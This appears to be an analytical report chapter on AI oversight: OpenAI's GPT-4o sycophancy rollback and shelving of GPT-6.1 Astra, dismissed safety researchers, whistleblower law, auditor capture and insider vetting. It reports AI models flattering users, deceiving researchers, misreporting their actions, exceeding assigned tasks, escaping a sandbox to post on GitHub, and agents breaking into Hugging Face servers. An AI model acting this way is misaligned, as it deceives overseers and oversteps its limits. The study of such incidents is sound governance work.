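On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

The update had done well in automated tests, and a small group of trial users had liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, or excessive flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' impression against the favourable results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

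The testers' impression was probably better evidence than it looked. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of the faulty updates and 10 per cent of the good ones. If they report unease, the chance of a fault rises from 10 to 40 per cent. If the suspected fault is flattery, favourable reactions from users should hardly lower that chance, because people tend to enjoy being flattered. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check.

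Seventeen months later OpenAI made the opposite choice and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 and expected a big improvement on tasks done without human help. In internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

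Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within authorised limits and the other of honestly reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

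| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Some testers felt that its behaviour was off | Worse results than its predecessor on two tests |
| Case for release | Good test results and pleased users | Expected gains on unassisted tasks |
| Product already on sale | The previous version of GPT-4o | GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier that month |
| Decision | Released, then withdrawn | Shelved, with GPT-6.2 Astra following in November |

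OpenAI could have waited with little downside in 2025 as well, since people were already using the earlier version, so the downside of waiting does not obviously explain the difference. The form of the warning may explain more, because staff can defend a cancelled launch to colleagues more easily with two bad test results than with a feeling. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception block a launch, even if nobody could measure them precisely and users seemed happy.

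OpenAI was also under far more scrutiny by September 2026. In July its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August, cited that incident and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability as signs of growing risk. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6.1's predecessor was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which called for stronger safeguards. At that level, an agent that exceeds its authority is more dangerous than a chatbot that flatters its users.

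Two cases are too few to show how much each change mattered. The 2026 decision is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned launch when its own tests go badly. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if experienced testers again had only a bad feeling about a model. Outsiders also cannot compare the shelved model with borderline ones that OpenAI released.

Formal tests miss some faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that had passed the company's existing checks for internal use. It had been told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub.

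OpenAI stopped staff from using the model, built new tests from the model's failures, and restored limited access with closer monitoring. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. The pause was a sensible response to late evidence. But OpenAI itself had approved the model, judged the repairs and decided to restore access, so all three decisions depended on its staff being willing to report bad news.

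### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal reported that the three worked on safety and had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, a spokesperson said an internal investigation had found that they went "outside established company procedures". At first OpenAI did not name the researchers, the organisation or the kind of information.

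The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were listed first on a 2025 paper that argued developers should preserve their ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. All three had posted on X in September 2026 to raise safety concerns or ask AI companies to slow down.

A week after the news broke, the three researchers published a letter to three bodies that oversee or advise OpenAI, among them the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch and CNBC, they denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also denied any part in a leak to the news site The Information about new OpenAI models whose designs made them harder to monitor.

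Each researcher's case was different. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented and the company's policies "were being developed in real time".

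Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor. According to the letter, OpenAI executives and board members supported this work, and he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from anything he shared.

Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had received access to the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she said, she told the executive within minutes.

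Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust". An internal memo praised their contributions to safety and denied that the company had punished them for speaking out. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, but did not directly answer questions about which policies they had broken or how the company protects employees who raise concerns.

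The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promises to bring outside safety auditors into the company and to keep its models easy to monitor. It also asked OpenAI to support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety experts. According to the memo, OpenAI accepted all of this, but the dispute was still unresolved two weeks later, when EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* described it as a disagreement over how staff may work with outside evaluators.

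### When sharing is a breach and when it is oversight

Martin and Mercer's definition of an insider requires a possible harm, which leaves open how to treat unauthorised disclosures. A company may regard any such disclosure as harmful because it exposes research or embarrasses the firm, but the same disclosure may also benefit the public if it helps an evaluator find a dangerous fault.

Much depends on facts that neither side had made public when the dispute broke out.

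| Conduct in dispute | How it could be a breach | How it could be legitimate | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak's contact with METR | He told METR more than OpenAI had cleared | METR needed the information for an investigation OpenAI had requested | OpenAI's terms with METR, and the messages |
| Balesni's work with other companies | Valuable research details reached competitors or outsiders | His managers knew, and he had removed those details | The shared material and the managers' replies |
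| Wang's access to email | She read private messages after her reason for access had ended | She opened one by mistake and reported it | Access logs and her request to IT |

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for strict rules. Its safety teams see some of its most valuable secrets, and a thief could also claim to have acted in the public interest. If that excuse always worked, the company could not give safety staff the access they need. Linwei Ding also gave Google an innocent explanation when an investigator first questioned him.

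The researchers also have a reasonable argument, because outside evaluators depend on company staff for much of what they learn. If the rules about what staff may tell evaluators are unclear, an employee can do the job in good faith and find out later that it was misconduct. Agreeing in writing beforehand who may send what to an evaluator would protect honest employees and make real leaks easier to recognise.

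Both accounts could also be partly true. A company may find a real breach and punish it more severely because the employee has been a nuisance. To test this, an investigator would have to compare the three employees' punishments with those of colleagues who broke similar rules but had not criticised the company. OpenAI's own investigation cannot settle the question for outsiders, and no independent review had been reported when Bot Mutiny summarised the dispute.

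Whatever the truth about the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from raising concerns. Wang said the message to those who remained was that if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups, they could be next, "without being told why". So far the evidence for this effect is mainly the researchers' account of their former colleagues' fears. The effect is plausible because employees respond to the danger they perceive. If an employee would forfeit \$2 million in shares on dismissal and sees a 5 per cent risk of being dismissed for objecting, the expected loss is \$100,000, before counting salary or career.

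OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. In April 2024 it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Aschenbrenner also said he had received an official warning for giving the board a memo about the risk of espionage, and that before his dismissal interviewers had asked about his team's loyalty to the company. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him because of his security concerns.

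OpenAI has since adopted a disclosure policy that lets any employee propose publishing an incident in which a model misbehaved. If staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This gives employees a way to get an incident published without leaking it, but it does not help much with concerns about a model that has not yet misbehaved or about a manager's conduct.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. OpenAI's governance framework lists it among the laws the company aims to comply with. The Act forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting violations of the Act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than \$1 billion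 in damage.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it leaves out contractors, including most raters and many red-teamers. It probably would not have helped a tester who complained about GPT-4o's flattery, because flattery does not obviously threaten a catastrophe. Someone who warned that an agent could break into critical computer systems would have a much stronger case.

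Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give each person who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation, and brief officers and directors every quarter. In court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. This rule suits cases of mixed motives, since the employee does not have to prove that retaliation was the only reason.

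European protection is broader in some ways. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. People may report internally or go straight to an authority. They may go public if the authority fails to act in time, or if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. The directive works through the laws of the member states, so it offers little to a researcher who lives and works in San Francisco.

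| Who receives the report | California's SB 53 | The EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A manager or internal investigator | Protected | Protected |
| A public authority | Protected, if it is federal or the state attorney general | Protected, if it is a competent authority |
| A private evaluator such as METR | Not among the listed recipients | Not a recognised reporting channel |
| The press or the public | Not among the listed recipients | Protected under certain conditions |

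Neither law clearly protects someone who gives confidential material to a private evaluator, an act that OpenAI's critics see as oversight. To be protected in California, an employee has to tell a manager, a colleague with the power to investigate, or the government. These people may be the least able to judge a technical claim about a model, or may have the most reason to play it down.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties, but it had not become law by the end of that year. The bill would protect employees and contractors who reported AI security weaknesses or serious dangers, and stop employers from using contracts to take those rights away. As introduced, it covered reports to regulators, Congress and the employer, but not to private evaluators.

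Companies can still require staff to keep secrets, within limits. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects. A 2016 federal law allows people to give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. But much of what worries safety researchers is legal. For example, no general law prohibits a company from ignoring a tester's unease or choosing a design that makes a model harder to monitor.

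Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox reported this in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on its governance team, had refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Such an agreement can silence people even if it is unenforceable, because few can afford to challenge it in court.

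### Who remains

Employees who lose faith in a company's approvers can leave, which changes who is left to object. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people had individually given up, and that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had co-led one of the safety teams, had left in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

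Departures can weaken a review. Suppose half of a 30-person team would object to a risky release. If ten of these objectors and four of their colleagues leave, five of the remaining 16 people would object. The chance that five reviewers picked at random would include no objectors then rises from 2 to 11 per cent. These numbers are invented, and Kokotajlo's count does not show that worried people left at a higher rate. But if they did, the company could look more united even though its models were no safer.

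Senior departures have a similar effect. By April 2025, only two of the five technical and security leaders OpenAI originally put on its Safety and Security Committee still held the same or similar roles there, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. People leave for many reasons. New members can be just as careful, but they are less likely to know why a predecessor insisted on a particular safeguard.

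David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. It had decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier, which supports that reply. But one cautious decision does not refute a complaint about culture, which concerns how the company treats people who raise inconvenient evidence. Robinson was well placed to see how OpenAI turned test results into public claims, though his resignation alone does not prove the complaint.

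*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, came out on 8 October, the same day as the dismissed researchers' letter. It urged staff at all the leading developers to follow Robinson's example. Leaving can deprive a company of scarce talent and of the credibility that well-known safety researchers bring. It also lets people speak without worrying about promotion.

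The case for staying is that somebody has to run the tests. GPT-6.1 Astra is publicly recorded as a failure because people inside OpenAI measured its behaviour and had enough influence for the result to count. If they had all resigned that summer, the company would have chosen their replacements, perhaps from applicants who worried less. Outsiders could not easily have run the tests, since they would have needed the company's permission even to use the model.

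The choice to stay or leave therefore depends on whether an objection can still change a decision. A tester whose findings can stop a launch gives up more influence by leaving than one who keeps losing arguments, like the testers who doubted the GPT-4o update. A tester who keeps losing may also, by staying, help the company present a review as more serious than it was. Employees often struggle to tell how much influence they have, because they see the decisions that go against them but not the launches that managers abandoned because they expected objections.

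## Outside evaluators and auditors who depend on the companies they judge

Outside evaluators usually need something from the company whose model they judge, nearly always access and sometimes a fee. These needs can make it harder for them to report bad news, even though they don't risk a job at the company, as an employee who objects to a release does. Capture happens when such needs lead an evaluator to serve the company's interests, and it can happen without a bribe or a lie.

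### How an honest auditor becomes useful to the client

The company usually chooses its own evaluator. Honest auditors interpret borderline evidence differently, and a company can exploit this by sounding out several firms before hiring one. Suppose each qualified firm has an independent 30 per cent chance of passing a borderline model. If the company sounds out three firms, the chance that at least one would pass the model is 66 per cent. With ten firms it is 97 per cent, so the public would learn almost nothing from a favourable report, even though every auditor is honest.

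The company also decides what the evaluator may see and for how long. A tester with a week will find fewer faults than one with a month, but both may report finding nothing serious.

Some companies also want to approve the report. METR, the non-profit that later investigated the Hugging Face incident, received more sensitive information than usual when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this and said that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. Disclosure lets readers take such an arrangement into account, but it doesn't show them what an evaluator left out because it expected the company to object.

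The prospect of a job at an AI company also puts pressure on evaluators, but more slowly. AI companies pay much more than charities and governments do, and they want to hire people who are good at finding faults in models. An evaluator who hopes to join a company may avoid annoying it, though finding embarrassing faults can also impress a future employer.

For an auditor who depends on fees, the temptation comes down to a comparison. Let $V$ be the future profit from a client, $\Delta$ the drop in the chance of keeping that client after an unfavourable report, $q$ the chance that someone exposes a softened report, and $L$ the auditor's loss if that happens. Softening the report pays if

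$$\Delta V > qL.$$

If a client is worth \$10 million to its auditor and reporting bad news lowers the chance of keeping the client by 40 percentage points, an honest report costs the auditor an average of \$4 million. If the auditor has a 2 per cent chance of being caught hiding the bad news, only a loss of more than \$200 million would deter it, but raising the chance to 20 per cent lowers that threshold to \$20 million.

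Few auditors are so calculating, but their clients' interests may still bias them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychologists who suggest that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

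### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on how to reduce capture comes from a study of factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Private auditors visit each plant in the study for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor.

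The system already had several safeguards. The regulator certified every audit team and reviewed the certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. So Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some measurements.

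Together with the regulator, they changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010, and the new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
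- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the plants that had polluted most.

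Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules. Changing who assigned, paid and checked the auditors was therefore enough to improve their reporting, without replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant under the new rules received all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. Non-randomized evidence from the study suggests that the accuracy bonus had its own effect.

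### What would carry over to AI

A common pool of money looks easiest to copy. AI companies could pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and a body that none of them controls could hire the auditors. The money in Gujarat was raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether the audited firms would accept a levy. Setting the fee would also be harder than in Gujarat, where the researchers could start from the regulator's price list for pollution samples, because there is no standard price for finding out whether a model deceives its developer.

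Random assignment needs many interchangeable auditors. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. METR, one of the best-known AI evaluators, lists 25 technical staff on its website. Choosing at random among three or four organisations would still prevent a company from picking the most lenient, but each evaluator would soon be assigned the same companies again. AI companies can also reasonably object to showing their most valuable secrets to an organisation they have not vetted. A workable compromise might let them reject an evaluator on security grounds if someone else judges whether the objection is genuine.

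A second team could re-check some AI tests by repeating a random fifth of them on the same version of the model and comparing the scores. But the most important conclusion in an AI audit is often a judgement, such as that the risk of sabotage is very low, and the second team can't check that by repeating a measurement.

Planted faults offer a partial substitute. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the principal secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Anthropic did something similar in 2025 when it trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Planted faults test an auditor's skill and effort, but they are less useful against capture, because an auditor who suspects a fault is planted can report it and still play down a real one.

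The pollution result also depended on a regulator that could punish plants. Gujarat's regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and those plants cut their emissions most. An accurate report on an AI model may have much less effect if it goes only to people who want to release the model.

Plants knew the audit dates in advance and could run their cleaning equipment on the day. AI evaluations would have a similar weakness, because a company could give evaluators a better-behaved version of its model. Evaluators therefore need a way to confirm that customers will get the version they tested.

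### Who funds AI evaluators and who lets them in

METR depends on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones or donations made at their direction. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and, in its reports on companies, disclosing any that remain.

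These rules deal well with fees. The donation rule names employees, but an outside investor in an AI company can have the same interest in good news about it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given METR access to models and free tokens, the units companies use to measure how much a model is used. METR calls its use of free tokens "significant". If a company withdrew this help, donors could replace the tokens but not the access to unreleased models.

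METR has to keep secrets to get that access. In February 2026 it described six levels of confidentiality covering its relationships with companies and its funding as well as technical information. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Such precautions seem reasonable after a contractor hired to evaluate Anthropic's models was linked to the Mythos Preview leak, but they also make it harder for outsiders to see whether a company is pressuring its evaluator.

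Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, started in London in 2023 with charitable grants, and it too needs early access from developers. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it deceived people so often. Anthropic released a later version instead, which it said behaved better. It was a good sign that Anthropic published such blunt advice, but the advice concerned a version that was never released, and readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic for the claim that the later version was less deceptive.

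Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute don't need clients because taxpayers fund them. The British institute's staff are civil servants, who for up to two years after leaving may need permission to take an outside job. This rule limits a future employer's influence better than a promise of impartiality does. But the institute tests unreleased models only because companies agree to it.

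The United States has a similar weakness. Newsday (2026) reported in June that an executive order had created a framework for the federal government to vet the most advanced systems for national security risks. The review can last up to a month before release, but developers can decline to take part. Less than two weeks earlier, President Trump had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead has a reason to rush reviews, regardless of who pays the reviewers.

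Outsiders also know little about how the American reviews work. In September a group of policy advocates objected to a confidential process and asked Trump to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Some secrecy about test results makes sense, since they could help an attacker. Secrecy about the rules of the review is harder to justify, because the public needs them to judge whether the test is demanding or a formality.

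### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic is a good test of independence because it covers more than a year and includes several disagreements.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have withstood a developer who tried to game the review. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again saw the unredacted text, and this time it also commented on what Anthropic had removed from the public version. It thought the report mostly presented its evidence clearly.

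The next review was much more critical. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had a section on the danger that AI would automate AI research, and in May METR wrote: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. It also said the argument missed a way AI could substantially speed up research.

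On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help with the research probably accounted for most of the speedup. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

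METR's record with Anthropic is better evidence of independence than any written policy. METR contradicted the company twice in six months, which a captured evaluator would have had little reason to do. Anthropic still gave METR internal data after the harsh review in May, so criticism did not end access at this company.

This is still only one company, and it chose to invite its critic. Developers who fear an outside assessment can decline it, leaving no report to study. The November finding may also have been less unwelcome than it sounds. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public ten days earlier, and investors may welcome the news that its models are improving twice as fast. A finding that a profitable model was unsafe to sell would have been a harder test of the relationship.

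Evaluators can also be biased toward alarming results. METR exists to warn people about catastrophic risks from AI, and its donors presumably support it because they take those risks seriously. An alarming result could help it raise money and attract staff. This does not show that METR exaggerated anything, but a critic who suspects it did should be able to check the evidence.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could speed up other developers, which is plausible because they could use an account of what makes AI research faster. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. Readers therefore have to trust that METR neither went easy on Anthropic nor overstated the acceleration.

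A company can also keep evidence private without redacting anything. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic did not request comment on any specific redactions in the February report. The report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, which it only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate.

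A second evaluator with the same access could repeat part of the analysis, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and publish only whether it reached the same result, so that Anthropic's secrets would stay private. This would also protect METR from accusations of bias in either direction.

Five days after the assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's work may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic did not accept in the filing that current models already met the threshold.

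### The White House auditor commitments

Outside audits will soon become more common. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

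The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

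The deadline for hiring an auditor awkwardly falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, which each company sets for itself. An auditor can truthfully confirm that a company meets a weak standard. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which may make it harder for one of them to set much weaker standards than the rest.

The company selects the auditor and presumably pays the fee. The results go to its board committee, which is better than sending them to the executives who want to launch, especially if the committee's members have no stake in the launch. But neither the four layers nor the new dates include a duty to publish the findings or give them to the government.

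Avani Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord has a serious gap because it does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, and independent review of auditors' work. Accreditation would be another way to verify competence and impartiality. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from such rules, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

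| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | White House commitments | Desai's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The plant, from certified firms | Researchers, at random | The company | The company, from qualified assessors |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The company | The company |
| Who sees the results | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | A committee of the company's board | Boards, regulators and customers |
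| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, with little effect | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of readings | Nobody specified | An independent quality reviewer |

Desai's proposals would prevent a company from hiring an audit firm that knows nothing about AI, let customers see what an audit had left out, and discourage firms from assessing controls they had helped to design.

However, they do not change the central incentive, because the company would still choose and pay its auditor. Gujarat's auditors had certificates, technical qualifications and a limit on how long they could keep a client, yet 29 per cent of their audits under the old rules were false. Accreditation works better when the accrediting body looks for bad work and punishes it. American accounting moved in that direction in 2002, when Congress created a non-profit board that decides who may audit public companies,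 investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to be required to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

The six companies could go further without waiting for a law. They already plan to meet about standards, and could use those meetings to set up a common fund, let an outside body assign the auditors, and pay a second firm to repeat a random part of each audit. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the assignments would not be very random at first. But an auditor who did not owe the job to the company would have less to lose by reporting that the company's controls had failed.

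## How AI companies vet, rotate and monitor overseers

Even with independent auditors, a company has to decide whom to trust with its models. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary by Martin and Mercer for the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes pre-trust personnel security measures, such as vetting, from in-trust measures, such as monitoring people who already have access. Governance and risk management support both. Companies also need measures for when trust ends because someone changes jobs, finishes a project or loses the company's confidence.

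Martin and Mercer also describe a widely accepted model in which a trustworthy person has good intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. An employer can test competence before hiring, and a person's record gives some evidence of integrity. But consistency shows only over time, and good intentions can turn bad, so the later stages are needed even when vetting is excellent.

### Vetting before access

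*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report on how AI companies protect themselves from spies. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. It has recruited people from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that include monitoring its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made an FBI veteran its head of corporate security. These appointments suggest that both companies take the danger seriously. Anthropic's term "strict personnel vetting" is vague, and could mean anything from checking a degree certificate to months of interviews with former colleagues.

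Companies first have to establish who an applicant is. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more attempts. It also warned that hostile states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they joined, a risk that identity checks do not address.

Background checks also do little against an applicant with a real and impressive record. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, over a recording device hidden in one of the company's conference rooms (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had attended MIT, worked at Meta, held a green card and lived in the United States for more than a decade. The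 charge is not a conviction, but if it is true, an ordinary background check would probably have found little reason to reject him.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. Developers sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. They agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who can read or alter an unreleased model's parameters, or who might reasonably obtain such access. The checks also cover people who can reach the systems that control this access.

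This rule applies to people with access to the model's files. It would normally exclude a rater who influences the model's behaviour but sees only its answers, and it might exclude an executive who can approve a release but cannot open the files. However, the Code's definition of insider threats includes senior management. Signatories also agree to check training data for signs of tampering, which could help against raters who sabotage preference data, even if nobody has vetted them.

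### Vetting raters and red-teamers

Some raters go through a background check. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, follows a woman it calls Katya, who applied to Mercor. An AI interviewed her on camera about her CV. The job offer then required her to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

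Her first project ended within days. Her next offer was to rate conversations between users and a chatbot, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Mercor could rely on its earlier check, but it had little time to ask about anything specific to the new job.

Conflicts of interest are harder to check because Mercor's managers refer to the AI developer only as "the client". A rater who owns shares in a competitor, or who blames a particular chatbot for losing a job, cannot declare a conflict with an unnamed company. Katya herself had lost work to ChatGPT. The secrecy also has an advantage because a rater who wants to sabotage one company's model may not know when they are working on it.

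A background check does not reveal the values a rater will apply to questions about harm or politics. Martin and Mercer note that the people who fine-tune AI systems are often poorly paid gig workers whose ethical values are largely unknown. Mercor could ask raters about their values, but rejecting people for their answers would narrow the range of opinion in the ratings.

When OpenAI invited outside experts to join its red-teaming network in 2023, its selection criteria included expertise, diversity of background and having no conflicts of interest. It also warned that projects often involved confidentiality agreements. Such an agreement discourages a tester from selling a working attack, but it can also make the tester reluctant to tell anyone else about a finding that the company ignores.

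A company that leaves vetting to outside vendors, as Anthropic did with its contractors, needs to test the vendors' vetting, for example by sending in applicants with false credentials to see how many get through.

### Foreign staff and the government's offer

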